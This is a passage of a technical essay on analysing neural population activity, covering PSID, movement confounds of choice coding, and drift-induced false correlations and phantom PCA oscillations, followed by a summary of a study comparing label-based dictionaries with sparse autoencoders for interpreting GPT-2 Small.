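Some methods start with the behaviour instead of a list of task variables. Sani, Abbaspourazad and colleagues introduced preferential subspace identification (PSID) in 2021. According to Shanechi Lab's *(I)PSID*, the software for the method, PSID learns a dynamical model of neural activity while giving priority to the dynamics relevant to a second signal, such as behaviour. *Identifying behavioral links to neural dynamics of multifiber photometry recordings* gives the model as

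$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C_y x_t + v_t, \qquad z_t = C_z x_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is neural activity, $z_t$ is behaviour, and $w_t$, $v_t$ and $\epsilon_t$ are noise. The latent state $x_t$ has two parts, one relevant to the behaviour and one irrelevant. PSID first projects future behaviour onto past neural activity to find the combinations of neural activity that best predict that behaviour. These combinations provide the relevant part of the state. PSID then fits the irrelevant part to the neural activity that the relevant part leaves unexplained.

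The order matters most when the model has few dimensions. Suppose a population has two independent signals, one with a variance of 9 that is unrelated to the arm and one with a variance of 1 that determines the arm's position. A one-dimensional model fitted to explain as much neural activity as possible will capture the first signal and predict nothing about the arm, while a one-dimensional PSID model will capture the second.

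Monash University's *New neural network explains human behaviours from dynamic brain activity* reports that PSID learned behaviourally relevant dynamics more accurately than a model fitted without behaviour, for nearly 27 joint angles of the arm and fingers. PSID has an advantage here because it uses the behaviour during fitting. The result shows that this information helps, but the other model may still have described neural activity well.

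*Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics* (Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi, 2024) replaces the earlier method's linear equations with recurrent neural networks. *BRAID* (2025) adds external inputs to a nonlinear model of this kind. For measured inputs only, this addresses the problem from the prefrontal recordings, where an unmeasured input could look like the circuit's own dynamics.

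None of these methods can identify what the remaining activity represents. The second part of the PSID state could reflect a decision, hunger, or a movement outside the camera's view, and it has the same rotation problem as any unsupervised decomposition. The first part may not be purely movement either, because PSID selects activity that predicts behaviour, which can include a choice signal if the animal moves differently for each choice.

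### How much choice coding remains

Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, studied how more than 50,000 neurons from 28 mice encode movement. The mice heard high or low tones, waited 1.2 seconds, and then licked left or right. Cameras filmed their faces and paws at 300 frames per second.

The mice's movements often predicted their choice before they licked. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the choice from the video and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.51 before the tones and 0.66 from the second half of the tones to the end of the delay. Some mice moved their jaws or paws more before one choice than the other, while others showed no predictive movements.

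Wang and colleagues then examined correct trials that the classifier got wrong, in which the mouse licked right after moving in a way the classifier associated with licking left, or the reverse. On such a right-lick trial, a neuron that tracks the choice should respond as it does on other right-lick trials, while a neuron that tracks the movement should respond as it does on trials with left-like movements. In ALM, 4.8 times as many neurons tracked the choice as tracked the uninstructed movements. The ratio was 4.3 in the midbrain and 1.2 in the medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls movements of the face and mouth. Subtracting the activity predicted from movement before measuring choice selectivity gave largely consistent results.

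This is good evidence that much choice coding in ALM is not a by-product of visible movement. But the ratios count neurons, so they do not measure what fraction of the choice signal survives. A neuron could also seem to follow the choice because it responds to a movement the classifier missed. Wang and colleagues leave open whether they captured all the relevant movements, and note that posture and hind-leg movements could fall outside the camera's view.

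A 16-dimensional summary of the video, learned by an autoencoder without labels, explained on average 155% more neural variance than tracking the nose, tongue and jaw. A network trained to predict neural activity directly from the video explained 76% more than the summary. A study that corrects for only three tracked body parts may therefore leave much of the movement-related activity in the data.

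Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports that posture and movement could not fully explain signals about previous trials in that area of the mouse brain. Its regression, which included both task and movement variables, predicted 32.8% of the variance on held-out trials. By contrast, *Dynamics of mesoscale brain network during visual discrimination learning*, from 2026, acknowledges that different movements on correct and incorrect lick trials might explain why many neurons were counted as encoding the task late in the response period.

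Unsupervised methods do not avoid the problem. *Constructing mesoscale functionomics by neural dynamics subspace clustering* (2026) describes 15 functional clusters found during a task in which mice had to lick or withhold licking. Spontaneous body movements largely explained the first principal component of every cluster. The decomposition captured the movement-related activity, but the researchers needed measurements of the body to recognize it.

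Sometimes even a better regression cannot separate a task variable from the movements that accompany it. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), which pools recordings from many laboratories, feedback signals were among the most widespread, but they may partly or mainly reflect the licking that follows a reward. The paper proposes two experiments to test this. One would stimulate the dopamine system directly, so that the mouse receives reinforcement without having to lick. The other would compare the same licking movements before and after the mouse has drunk enough for the reward to lose its value.

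## Slow drift produces false findings in both methods

Cameras can reveal many of the movements missing from a list of task variables, but recordings also change for reasons that cameras don't capture. Over tens or hundreds of trials, an electrode moves away from a neuron, or the animal gets tired, bored or full. These slow changes can make a regression link a neuron to an unrelated variable and make PCA produce oscillations that are not in the data.

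In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes his study as a satirical demonstration of a common statistical error.

### Why unrelated slow signals correlate

The standard test for a regression coefficient treats trials as independent. But a slow signal that is high on one trial will probably be high on the next, so the second trial adds little information. Chance correlations are therefore larger than the test assumes.

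Let $x$ and $y$ be two unrelated signals measured on $T$ trials, and let $\rho_x(k)$ be the correlation between values of $x$ that are $k$ trials apart. If the statistics of both signals stay the same over time and the recording is long, the correlation $r$ between them varies over repeated experiments with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)\Big)$$

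The standard test assumes a variance of $1/T$. Suppose $\rho(k) = 0.9^k$ for both signals. The bracket is then about 9.5, so 200 trials contain as much information about the correlation as 21 independent ones. Chance correlations are typically 3.1 times as large as the test assumes, and a test that should produce 5% false positives produces about 53%. Adding trials does not lower this rate, because the actual and assumed variances shrink by the same factor.

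The error arises only when both signals change slowly. If the experimenter draws the stimulus independently on each trial, $\rho_y(k) = 0$ and the bracket is 1, however much the neuron drifts. Regression on the strengths of motion and colour in the dots task therefore avoids this problem.

In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) defines a genuine correlation between two time series as one that holds consistently when the experiment is repeated. Correlations produced by drift do not meet this definition, because drift can make a neuron's firing rise with a variable in one session and fall with it in the next.

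### Random walks that pass as value neurons

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, used this argument to challenge a widely accepted finding. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, encode action values, meaning the reward an animal expects from each available action. Researchers can't observe these values, so they usually estimate them from the animal's choices and rewards:

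$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,\big(R(t) - Q_i(t)\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the value of action $i$, $R$ is the reward, and the update applies only when the animal chooses action $i$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, each update moves the value a tenth of the way toward $R$, so the values change slowly. Researchers then regress a neuron's spike counts on the values of two actions and classify the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient is significant.

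Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal learning through four blocks of trials with different reward probabilities. Separately, they simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, with a standard deviation of 0.1 spikes per second for the change on each trial. These neurons had no connection to the task, yet 42% were classified as action-value neurons. Slightly fewer than 10% would be expected by chance from two tests at the 5% level.

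The same procedure also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so passing the test gave no information about which of the two kinds a neuron was.

They then paired the simulated values with neurons recorded in unrelated experiments. 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats passed. So did 43% of neurons from the rat nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, which are also in the basal ganglia. Prominent studies of the striatum had reported 10% to 40%, depending on the significance threshold.

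Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the error. A random walk drifts for as long as the session lasts, so extra trials add little independent evidence but lower the correlation needed for significance.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron with action values from other sessions. A neuron passes only if it correlates more strongly with the values from its own session than with nearly all of the others. This test reduced the pass rate for random-walk neurons to chance, but it also detected fewer of the true value neurons, 29% instead of 42%. In the accumbens and pallidum recordings, now paired with the rats' own action values, it reduced the share of neurons identified as value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. With two tests at the 1% threshold used there, about 2% of neurons would pass by chance.

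They also raised an objection unrelated to drift. A neuron might encode the policy, the probability of choosing one action over the other. Because the policy depends on $Q_1 - Q_2$, the neuron correlates with both values, but often only one coefficient is significant because spike counts are noisy. In simulations, the regression misclassified 38% of policy neurons as action-value neurons, even though the simulated animal learned without computing any action values. This error is closer to an omitted-variable problem, and labels from other sessions cannot correct it because a policy neuron really is related to behaviour in its own session.

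### The defence of value coding

*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed the group's recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats that chose between the arms of a T-shaped maze. It repeated the comparison with other sessions and added three tests. One used "pseudosessions", in which a learning model fitted to the same animal generated new choices and rewards. The other two used versions of phase randomization, which splits a neuron's activity into sine waves and shifts each wave by a random amount. This surrogate activity has the same strength at each frequency as the original but no relation to the task.

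The three added tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Comparison with other sessions found somewhat fewer of these neurons, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and other parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues had first checked the tests on simulated neurons unrelated to the task, and all four produced about 5% false positives. The underlying signal in these neurons followed

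$$x(t) = 0.8\,x(t-1) + \varepsilon$$

so only about 11% of a random change remained after ten trials. The check therefore doesn't cover drift that lasts for much of a session. With slower drift, Harris found that phase randomization produced many more false positives than other methods.

The comparison with other sessions is more convincing, but it may have been too strict in this experiment. Blocks lasted about 40 trials, and the better arm always switched sides between them, so action values in different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A true value neuron would therefore also correlate with values from other sessions, making its correlation with its own session's values harder to distinguish.

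Shin and colleagues used a binomial test to decide whether an area had more value neurons than expected by chance. This test treats neurons as independent, but neurons from one session share the same action values and may share the same drift, so the test could overstate significance.

The difference between the two action values served as a proxy for policy, and their sum as a proxy for the overall value of the situation. Depending on the brain area, 26–63% of the neurons that responded to an action value also correlated with the sum, and 13–43% with the difference. Monkey recordings showed a similar mixture in a task where values varied randomly from trial to trial, which prevents slow drift from mimicking value signals.

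In several areas, value-related activity therefore seems to exceed what drift can explain. The evidence for a separate class of action-value neurons is weaker, because most neurons that passed also tracked related variables.

A more recent approach is to create value signals experimentally. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. Stimulation gives better evidence than recording alone about what causes a value signal. But identifying the signal still required relating firing to slowly changing estimates of $Q$, so the same precautions against drift apply.

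### Sine waves from smooth data

PCA doesn't use labels, so it can't produce a false correlation with one, but drift still determines the shape of its components. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA can return sine waves from data that contain no oscillation. According to the summary in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), these waves can come from noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component has its own frequency, and slower components explain more variance.

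The time courses of the principal components are eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, where $X$ is the mean-subtracted data matrix, here with one row per trial. Dividing $XX^\top$ by the number of neurons gives a matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{st}$ is the average, over neurons, of activity on trial $s$ times activity on trial $t$.

Suppose that $C_{st}$ depends only on how far apart the two trials are, so $C_{st} = c(s-t)$. This is a reasonable approximation if the neurons drift at random and no moment in the session is special. Now multiply $C$ by a wave with frequency $\omega$, using $e^{i\omega t}$ to represent a sine and cosine together:

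$$\sum_t c(s-t)\,e^{i\omega t} = e^{i\omega s}\sum_k c(k)\,e^{-i\omega k}$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on $s$, so the wave is an eigenvector of $C$. That number is the eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the wave's frequency contributes to the data on average. In smooth data, low frequencies contribute most, so the slowest waves become the first components. Individual neurons don't have to oscillate, because sums of sine waves can reproduce curves of any shape.

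The equation is exact only if the end of the session wraps around to its beginning. Real recordings don't wrap around, which changes the waves somewhat. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a corresponding link between principal components and Fourier transforms for physical systems with the same statistics at every position.

Random walks don't quite satisfy the assumption, because their variance grows over time, but they give a similar result. After mean subtraction, component $k$ has approximately the time course $\cos(\pi k t/T)$ and explains a fraction $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first component is half a cosine cycle with 61% of the variance, the second is a full cycle with 15%, and the third is one and a half cycles with 7%. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the first two components against each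 other gives a parabola, which looks like an orderly progression through the session even though each neuron's activity drifted randomly and independently of the others.

### Sine waves from shifted data

Random shifts in time, like smoothness, can make PCA produce sine waves. In a blog post with code, Konstantin (2012) created one irregular signal from 50 random levels, each held for five steps, then made 1,000 copies and shifted each by a random amount, moving values that ran off one end to the other. PCA on the copies gave sine waves. Because the shifts wrap around, the average product of the values at two time points depends only on the distance between those points, so the argument above holds exactly.

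Smaller shifts occur in populations assembled from separate sessions. Kobak and colleagues found a likely example in the monkey recordings with two vibrations, where the second and third decision components resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

They explain this with neurons that all follow the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but with slightly different timing. If neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and time shift $\tau_i$, its activity for a small shift is

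$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

With no shifts, a single component would describe every neuron. Random shifts add a second pattern, the derivative $z'$, which rises and then dips below zero. Larger shifts also make the second derivative visible, which has three bumps of alternating sign. If the bell has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and the shifts have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the second component has about a tenth as much variance as the first. A researcher could mistake a component that large for a second signal.

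The same patterns appear outside neuroscience. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, by hardmath123, describes looping curves that appeared when someone applied PCA to snapshots of a neural network's parameters during training. It also describes periodic effects in a 1994 analysis of human genetic data. Later papers explained both as general consequences of using PCA on such data. *the purposeful drunkard* describes a related problem in transformers, the networks behind language models. Each layer adds an update to the activations from the layer before, so a path through the layers may be a random walk, which would reveal no pattern in the processing.

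Some regular components are real, however. *From Neurons to Neutrons* studied networks trained on modular arithmetic and nuclear physics, and checked their learned number representations against the known signature of phantom oscillations. The first components had features not expected from noise, such as a split between even and odd proton numbers.

### A simulation of both errors

A reader can reproduce both errors with a short program:

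1. Generate 500 neurons over 200 trials. For each neuron, draw 200 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and take their running total.
2. Generate a label the same way, with new random numbers.
3. Regress each neuron on the label and count the coefficients with $p < 0.05$.
4. Subtract each neuron's mean and apply PCA to the 200 × 500 matrix.
5. Repeat everything without the running totals, so that all values are independent noise.

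The formulas for random walks and random matrices give these approximate expectations:

| Result | Random walks | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons significantly related to the label | 80% | 5% |
| Variance explained by the first component | 61% | 1.3% |
| Shape of the first component | Half a cosine cycle | Irregular |

The regression also produces a convincing axis. With the label's mean subtracted as well, the coefficients for all neurons are $\beta = X^\top y/(y^\top y)$, and projecting the activity onto them gives

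$$X\beta = \frac{XX^\top y}{y^\top y}$$

Multiplying the label $y$ by $XX^\top$, whose eigenvectors gave the sine waves, strengthens the slow waves in $y$ and weakens the fast ones. The projected activity is therefore a smoothed copy of the label, with a typical correlation of around 0.8, even though no neuron encodes the label. A TDR plot made this way would appear to show a population tracking the variable. PCA denoising would not remove this false signal, because most of the drift lies in the leading components.

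The regression can be corrected by generating 999 more random-walk labels and counting a neuron only if its correlation with the original label is among the strongest 50 of its 1,000 correlations. On average over many runs, about 5% of neurons will pass, but the share in any single run can be well above or below that because all 500 neurons are tested against the same label.

### Safeguards for regression

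Testing predictions on held-out trials often fails to prevent these false findings. Harris simulated ten neurons with slow drifts over 200 trials and tried to predict a label from them. In one version the label switched between two values in blocks of 50 to 70 trials, and in the other it drifted like the neurons. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulations in which each method found a relationship that did not exist.

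| Method | Block label | Drifting label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out trials chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out stretches of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Training only on earlier trials | 1% | 61% |
| Conservative linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

A held-out trial has nearly the same drift as its neighbours in the training set, so it is not an independent test. Holding out whole blocks of consecutive trials helps less than one might expect, because a chance relationship in the training trials can continue into the held-out block.

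The linear shift method compares the middle part of the label with neural activity at the same time and at other times. Harris used shifts of up to 19 trials in either direction, and counted a relationship only if the true alignment predicted better than every shifted one. The method detected all genuine relationships with the block label and 89% of those with the drifting label. The guarantee against false positives holds if at least one of the two signals has the same statistics throughout the session. A neuron that always fires less toward the end of a session would not meet this condition.

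Harris recommends pseudosessions when the experimenter generated the label at random. The program that chose the original sequence can produce as many alternatives as needed, and the comparison is valid however the neurons drift. Shin and colleagues had to simulate the rats' choices instead, so their version also depends on how well the learning model describes the rats' behavior.

If the animal controls the variable, such as its choices or running speed, labels from other sessions are better. Harris advises at least five sessions recorded under the same conditions. Even then, differences between sessions can create a correlation. For instance, if recording quality and performance both decline from day to day, neural activity will match behaviour from its own session best, though neither affects the other.

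Removing the drift beforehand is riskier. Tafazoli and colleagues included elapsed time as a variable in their regression, which removes a steady trend but not a drift that changes direction. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, examine similar errors in economic data and suggest analyzing the changes between successive values. In the simulation above, this turns the random walks back into independent noise and eliminates both errors. Drift in real recordings is harder to remove. Harris notes that a neuron may disappear halfway through a recording when the electrode moves, which a standard model of gradual drift would not correct.

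### Safeguards for PCA

For PCA, the comparison data should be as smooth as the recording. Shuffling the trials destroys this smoothness, so any slowly changing recording differs from its shuffled version, whether or not it contains an oscillation. Testing components on held-out neurons doesn't help either. Two halves of a random-walk population have nearly the same matrix $C$, so components found in one half explain a similar share of the variance in the other.

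Phase randomization preserves the strength of each frequency, so applying it to each neuron separately shows what components to expect from equally smooth but unrelated neurons. But it also forces the end of each signal to join up with its beginning, which is one reason Harris found so many false positives with it. In the random-walk simulation, it would replace the half-cycle component, which explains 61% of the variance, with two full-cycle waves that explain about 30% each. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the half-cycle trend was real. Comparison data generated from new random walks would avoid this error, provided that random walks describe the drift well.

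Checking individual neurons for the supposed oscillation also helps. If it appears only after PCA, smoothness or timing shifts between neurons are the more likely explanation. Recording all the neurons simultaneously removes the shifts caused by combining sessions, but neurons can still differ in how quickly they respond.

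## One language task with known variables

A language model with fixed weights produces the same activations every time it processes the same text, so its activations don't drift slowly as brain recordings do. Researchers can write as many sentences as they need, vary each task variable independently, and overwrite activations to see how the output changes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used these advantages to compare directions computed from labels with directions found by sparse autoencoders.

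Their way of using labels is closer to TDR than a linear probe is, because TDR and probes run the regression in opposite directions.

### Encoding and decoding

TDR predicts activity from task variables (what neuroscientists call encoding), while a linear probe predicts a task variable from activity (decoding). Both give one weight per neuron, but the weights mean different things.

The two neurons with shared noise, from the discussion of Langdon and Engel's stimulation test, show the difference. Let the signal $s$ and the noise $n$ be independent, with mean zero and variance one:

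$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The encoding weights are $(1, 0)$ and the decoding weights are $(1, -1)$. The decoder therefore weights neuron 2 as heavily as neuron 1, although neuron 2's activity is unrelated to the signal.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this example, with a heartbeat as the noise, to warn against treating decoder weights as a map of where the brain represents something. A decoder's weights reflect both amplifying the signal and suppressing the noise. In another of the paper's examples, a channel with no information about the label gets twice the weight of the informative channel.

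They also derive a formula that converts decoding weights $w$ into encoding weights $a$. For a single decoder it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the neurons. The product $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance of each neuron with the decoder's output. In the example,

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

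The decoder's output is $s$, which has variance one, so the conversion returns the encoding weights $(1, 0)$.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel recordings in which the signal made up only 10% of the data. The weights of an ordinary logistic decoder correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalties that favoured sparse or small weights raised the correlation to 0.65 and 0.76, respectively. After conversion, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three decoders. So even when a decoder's weights are sparse, the channels with nonzero weights may not carry the signal. The conversion is still used in brain decoding, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

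The right weights depend on the purpose. The weights $(1, -1)$ read the signal from the two neurons perfectly, but $(1, 0)$ is better for changing it. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activity has the same effect as raising $s$ by one, while adding $(1, -1)$ has the same effect as raising $s$ by two and lowering the noise by one.

Some differences from TDR remain after the conversion. For a least-squares probe with one label, the conversion gives the same direction as regressing each neuron on that label alone. If the label is correlated with another variable, as choice was with movement in the mice, the omitted-variable bias remains. TDR can reduce this bias by including several variables in one regression.

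For a label with two values, there is an even simpler way to get an encoding direction. Code the label as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean activity for each value. The regression of each neuron on the label has the slope

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{2}$$

so the difference of class means has the same direction as the regression vector. In the two-neuron example, neuron 2 has the same mean whatever the signal, and the difference points along $(1, 0)$. If the other task variables vary independently of the label, TDR's regression with all variables gives the same vector apart from sampling error. A difference of means is therefore closer to TDR than a trained probe is, although TDR goes on to denoise and orthogonalize its vectors.

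The unsupervised methods applied to brains and language models also differ in how many components they use. Zimnik and colleagues used at most 50 factors for populations of hundreds of neurons, while Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 or more latents on vectors of 64 numbers. A decomposition with too few components has to merge signals, whereas a sparse autoencoder has enough latents to split one signal among many.

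### Choosing between two names

Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three task variables describe such a sentence: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and the position (whether the recipient comes first or second).

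The dataset contained 216 names in sentences built from three templates. GPT-2 Small gave the right continuation about 91% of the time. It gave the recipient a higher probability than the repeated name in about 99% of sentences. The average difference in log-probability was 3.3, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1. Makelov and colleagues used this difference to measure how well the model still did the task after they changed its activations.

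Earlier work by Kevin Wang and others had traced the computation to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. An attention head copies information from earlier words to the current one. It computes a vector called a query at the current word and a vector called a key at each earlier word, and it copies more from words whose keys better match the query. Some of the 26 heads detect the repeated name and its position. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads copy less from the repeated name. The name movers then mostly copy the recipient's name.

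The task was suitable for a comparison because Makelov and colleagues had good reason to think that the model used these three variables, and they knew which heads should carry each one.

### A dictionary built from labels

Their supervised dictionary has one vector for every value of every variable, so "Mary as recipient" and "Mary as repeated name" have separate vectors. The dictionary approximates an activation vector $a$ as the overall mean $\bar a$ plus three of these vectors:

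$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{position}=\text{first}}$$

Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each value of a variable by averaging the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall mean. They did this separately for the queries, keys and other vectors of each attention head, using 20,000 sentences.

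Suppose one entry of the activation vector averages 5 over all sentences, 7 when Mary is the recipient, 4 when John is the repeated name, and 5.5 when the recipient comes first. The corresponding entries of the three vectors are $+2$, $-1$ and $+0.5$, and the approximation of this entry for a sentence with all three values is $5 + 2 - 1 + 0.5 = 6.5$.

Averages work here because the variables are independent. If Mary usually appeared with John, the average for Mary would include part of John's effect. For such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend the least-squares regression behind TDR, with a separate column for each value that is 1 when a sentence has that value and 0 otherwise. Every sentence has exactly one recipient, so the recipient columns always add up to 1, as do the position columns. Because of this linear dependence, the solution requires a pseudo-inverse instead of the ordinary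 inverse.

The method still depends on choosing suitable variables. When Makelov and colleagues instead described each sentence by its first, second and third names, the approximation was poor. This is probably because an additive model can recover the repeated name and the recipient from this description, but not their positions. The repeated name is the third name, and adding the first two names and subtracting the third leaves the recipient. But the recipient comes first only when the third name matches the second, and a sum of separate effects for the three names cannot represent that match.

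Another alternative, which used one vector for each combination of a name and a position, gave approximations nearly identical to those from the original three separate variables. A good fit can therefore rule out some descriptions of the activity while leaving more than one possible.

### The sparse autoencoders

Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE for comparison, one on sentences from the task and one on general web text. Both used the standard design with a penalty on the sum of the latents.

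| | Supervised dictionary | Task SAEs | Web-text SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20,000 labelled sentences | 20,000 sentences without labels | 250 million activation vectors |
| Vectors in the dictionary | One per value of each variable | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Vectors active at once | 3 | Under 25 for most SAEs | 2 to 12 for most SAEs |

The web-text SAEs match how researchers normally use the method, which is to find concepts without choosing a task first. They were at a disadvantage because they had to represent all kinds of text and 20% to 90% of their latents were hardly ever active. Makelov and colleagues did not tune either kind exhaustively, so the results are not the best that SAEs of that period could achieve.

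### Approximation

The first test checks whether a dictionary captures the information the model needs for the task. Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of heads with their approximations $\hat a$ and measured the difference in log-probability between the two names. A complete dictionary would leave this difference unchanged.

They then did the reverse and kept only what the dictionary had missed, by replacing $a$ with $\bar a + (a - \hat a)$. If nothing relevant is left over, this should do as much damage as replacing the activations with their mean. The score is

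$$1 - \frac{|D_{\text{mean}} - D_{\text{left}}|}{|D_{\text{mean}} - D_{\text{clean}}|}$$

where $D$ is the log-probability difference with the mean, with the leftover activity, or without any change. If the difference is 3.3 in the unchanged model, 0.3 with the mean and 0.6 with the leftover activity, the score is $1 - 0.3/3 = 0.9$.

The supervised dictionary did well on both measures, using only three vectors per activation. The task SAEs were clearly worse but still usable. For almost every set of activations, replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions changed the log-probability difference by at most 20% as much as replacing them with their mean did. The web-text SAEs did notably worse than the task SAEs.

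### Control

A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately without separating the variables in them. The second test therefore measures how well a dictionary can change one variable and leave the others alone. With the supervised dictionary, changing the recipient from Mary to Anna takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Anna}}$$

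Researchers can find the right result for an edit by writing the sentence with Anna and copying its activations into the same heads. Makelov and colleagues counted how often the edited model predicted the same next word as the model with the copied activations. With supervised edits, the two agreed in more than 80% of cases for every group of heads tested. For the repeated name, this is weak evidence that the edits worked, because the unedited model often agreed with the copied-activation model nearly as much.

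SAE latents have no labels, so it isn't obvious which ones to edit. Makelov and colleagues let an algorithm choose. With $a_s$ for the original activation and $a_t$ for the activation of the changed sentence, it looks for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $Q$ to add that bring the two as close as possible:

$$\min_{R,\,Q}\;\Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i\in Q}\beta_i u_i - a_t\Big\rVert_2 \quad\text{with at most } k \text{ latents in total}$$

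Here $u_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $\alpha_i$ its value in the original sentence, and $\beta_i$ its value in the changed one. Finding the best sets is too slow, so the algorithm picks latents one at a time.

This procedure favors the SAEs because it can select different latents for every sentence and has access to the target activation. It can also put them at a disadvantage, because the latents that bring two vectors closest together may not be the ones that most influence the output.

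With up to six changes, the task SAEs could edit the position and, to a small extent, the recipient. The successful edits removed more of the activation than the supervised ones did, though not all of it. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and some edits failed even then. Most of these SAEs have at most 12 latents active on typical text, so an edit with 32 changes may replace nearly the whole activation. Many of the edits came close to that by the measure Makelov and colleagues used.

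As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task sentences but fixed the dictionary directions at their random starting values. These SAEs did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs, which shows that the learned directions helped, but about as well as the web-text SAEs. The random directions had the advantage of encoders trained on the task, but this is still a poor result for the web-text SAEs, which most resemble SAEs in normal use.

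### Interpretability

The third test looks for a description of each latent. Makelov and colleagues compared the sentences that activate a latent with those that have some property, such as "the recipient is Mary" or "the repeated name is John and comes first". They scored the match with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of activating sentences that have the property and the recall $R$ is the share of sentences with the property that activate the latent. They also allowed groups of up to 10 names for the task SAEs and up to 30 for the web-text SAEs.

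Many latents in both kinds of SAE matched a property well, and the properties were consistent with the known roles of the heads. For example, the outputs of name movers had latents for particular recipients. One latent responded when the recipient's name began with "E". On web text, it activated just before words beginning with "E" and raised the probability of such words. The first letter was not one of the three task variables, so the supervised dictionary had no vector for it.

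The descriptions also had some causal support. When Makelov and colleagues removed all latents with an $F_1$ below 0.6, the model often kept much of its ability to do the task. When they instead removed the latents with an $F_1$ of at least 0.6, it lost much of that ability. For the task SAEs, editing with the latents that best matched a variable worked almost as well as letting the algorithm choose any latents.

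The same SAEs contained many readable latents but gave weak control. One explanation is that latents often stood for small, overlapping groups of names. Suppose one latent is active for Mary and Anna, another for Anna and Ruth, and a third for Ruth and Mary. Each latent is easy to describe, but Mary's representation is the sum of two latents, and changing Mary to Anna means replacing the third latent with the second. With larger groups and more overlap, an edit has to change more latents. Makelov and colleagues think both kinds of SAE resemble this arrangement more than the others they considered.

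The supervised dictionary passes the interpretability test by construction, because its vectors come from the labels. Makelov and colleagues therefore gave it a harder one. How strongly a query matches a key depends on their dot product, which the dictionary splits into contributions from pairs of vectors:

$$q^\top k \approx \sum_{i,j} v_i^\top u_j$$

Here $v_i$ are the vectors that make up the query and $u_j$ are those that make up the key, excluding the overall means. Most contributions were close to zero, and most of the others were expected from earlier work. One new contribution appeared in a name mover called L10H0, where a match between recipient vectors reduced attention to the recipient, just as a match between repeated-name vectors reduced attention to the repeated name. This head seems to tell the two names apart by position alone. The labels determined in advance which variables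 Makelov and colleagues could see, but not how the model combines them.

### Occlusion

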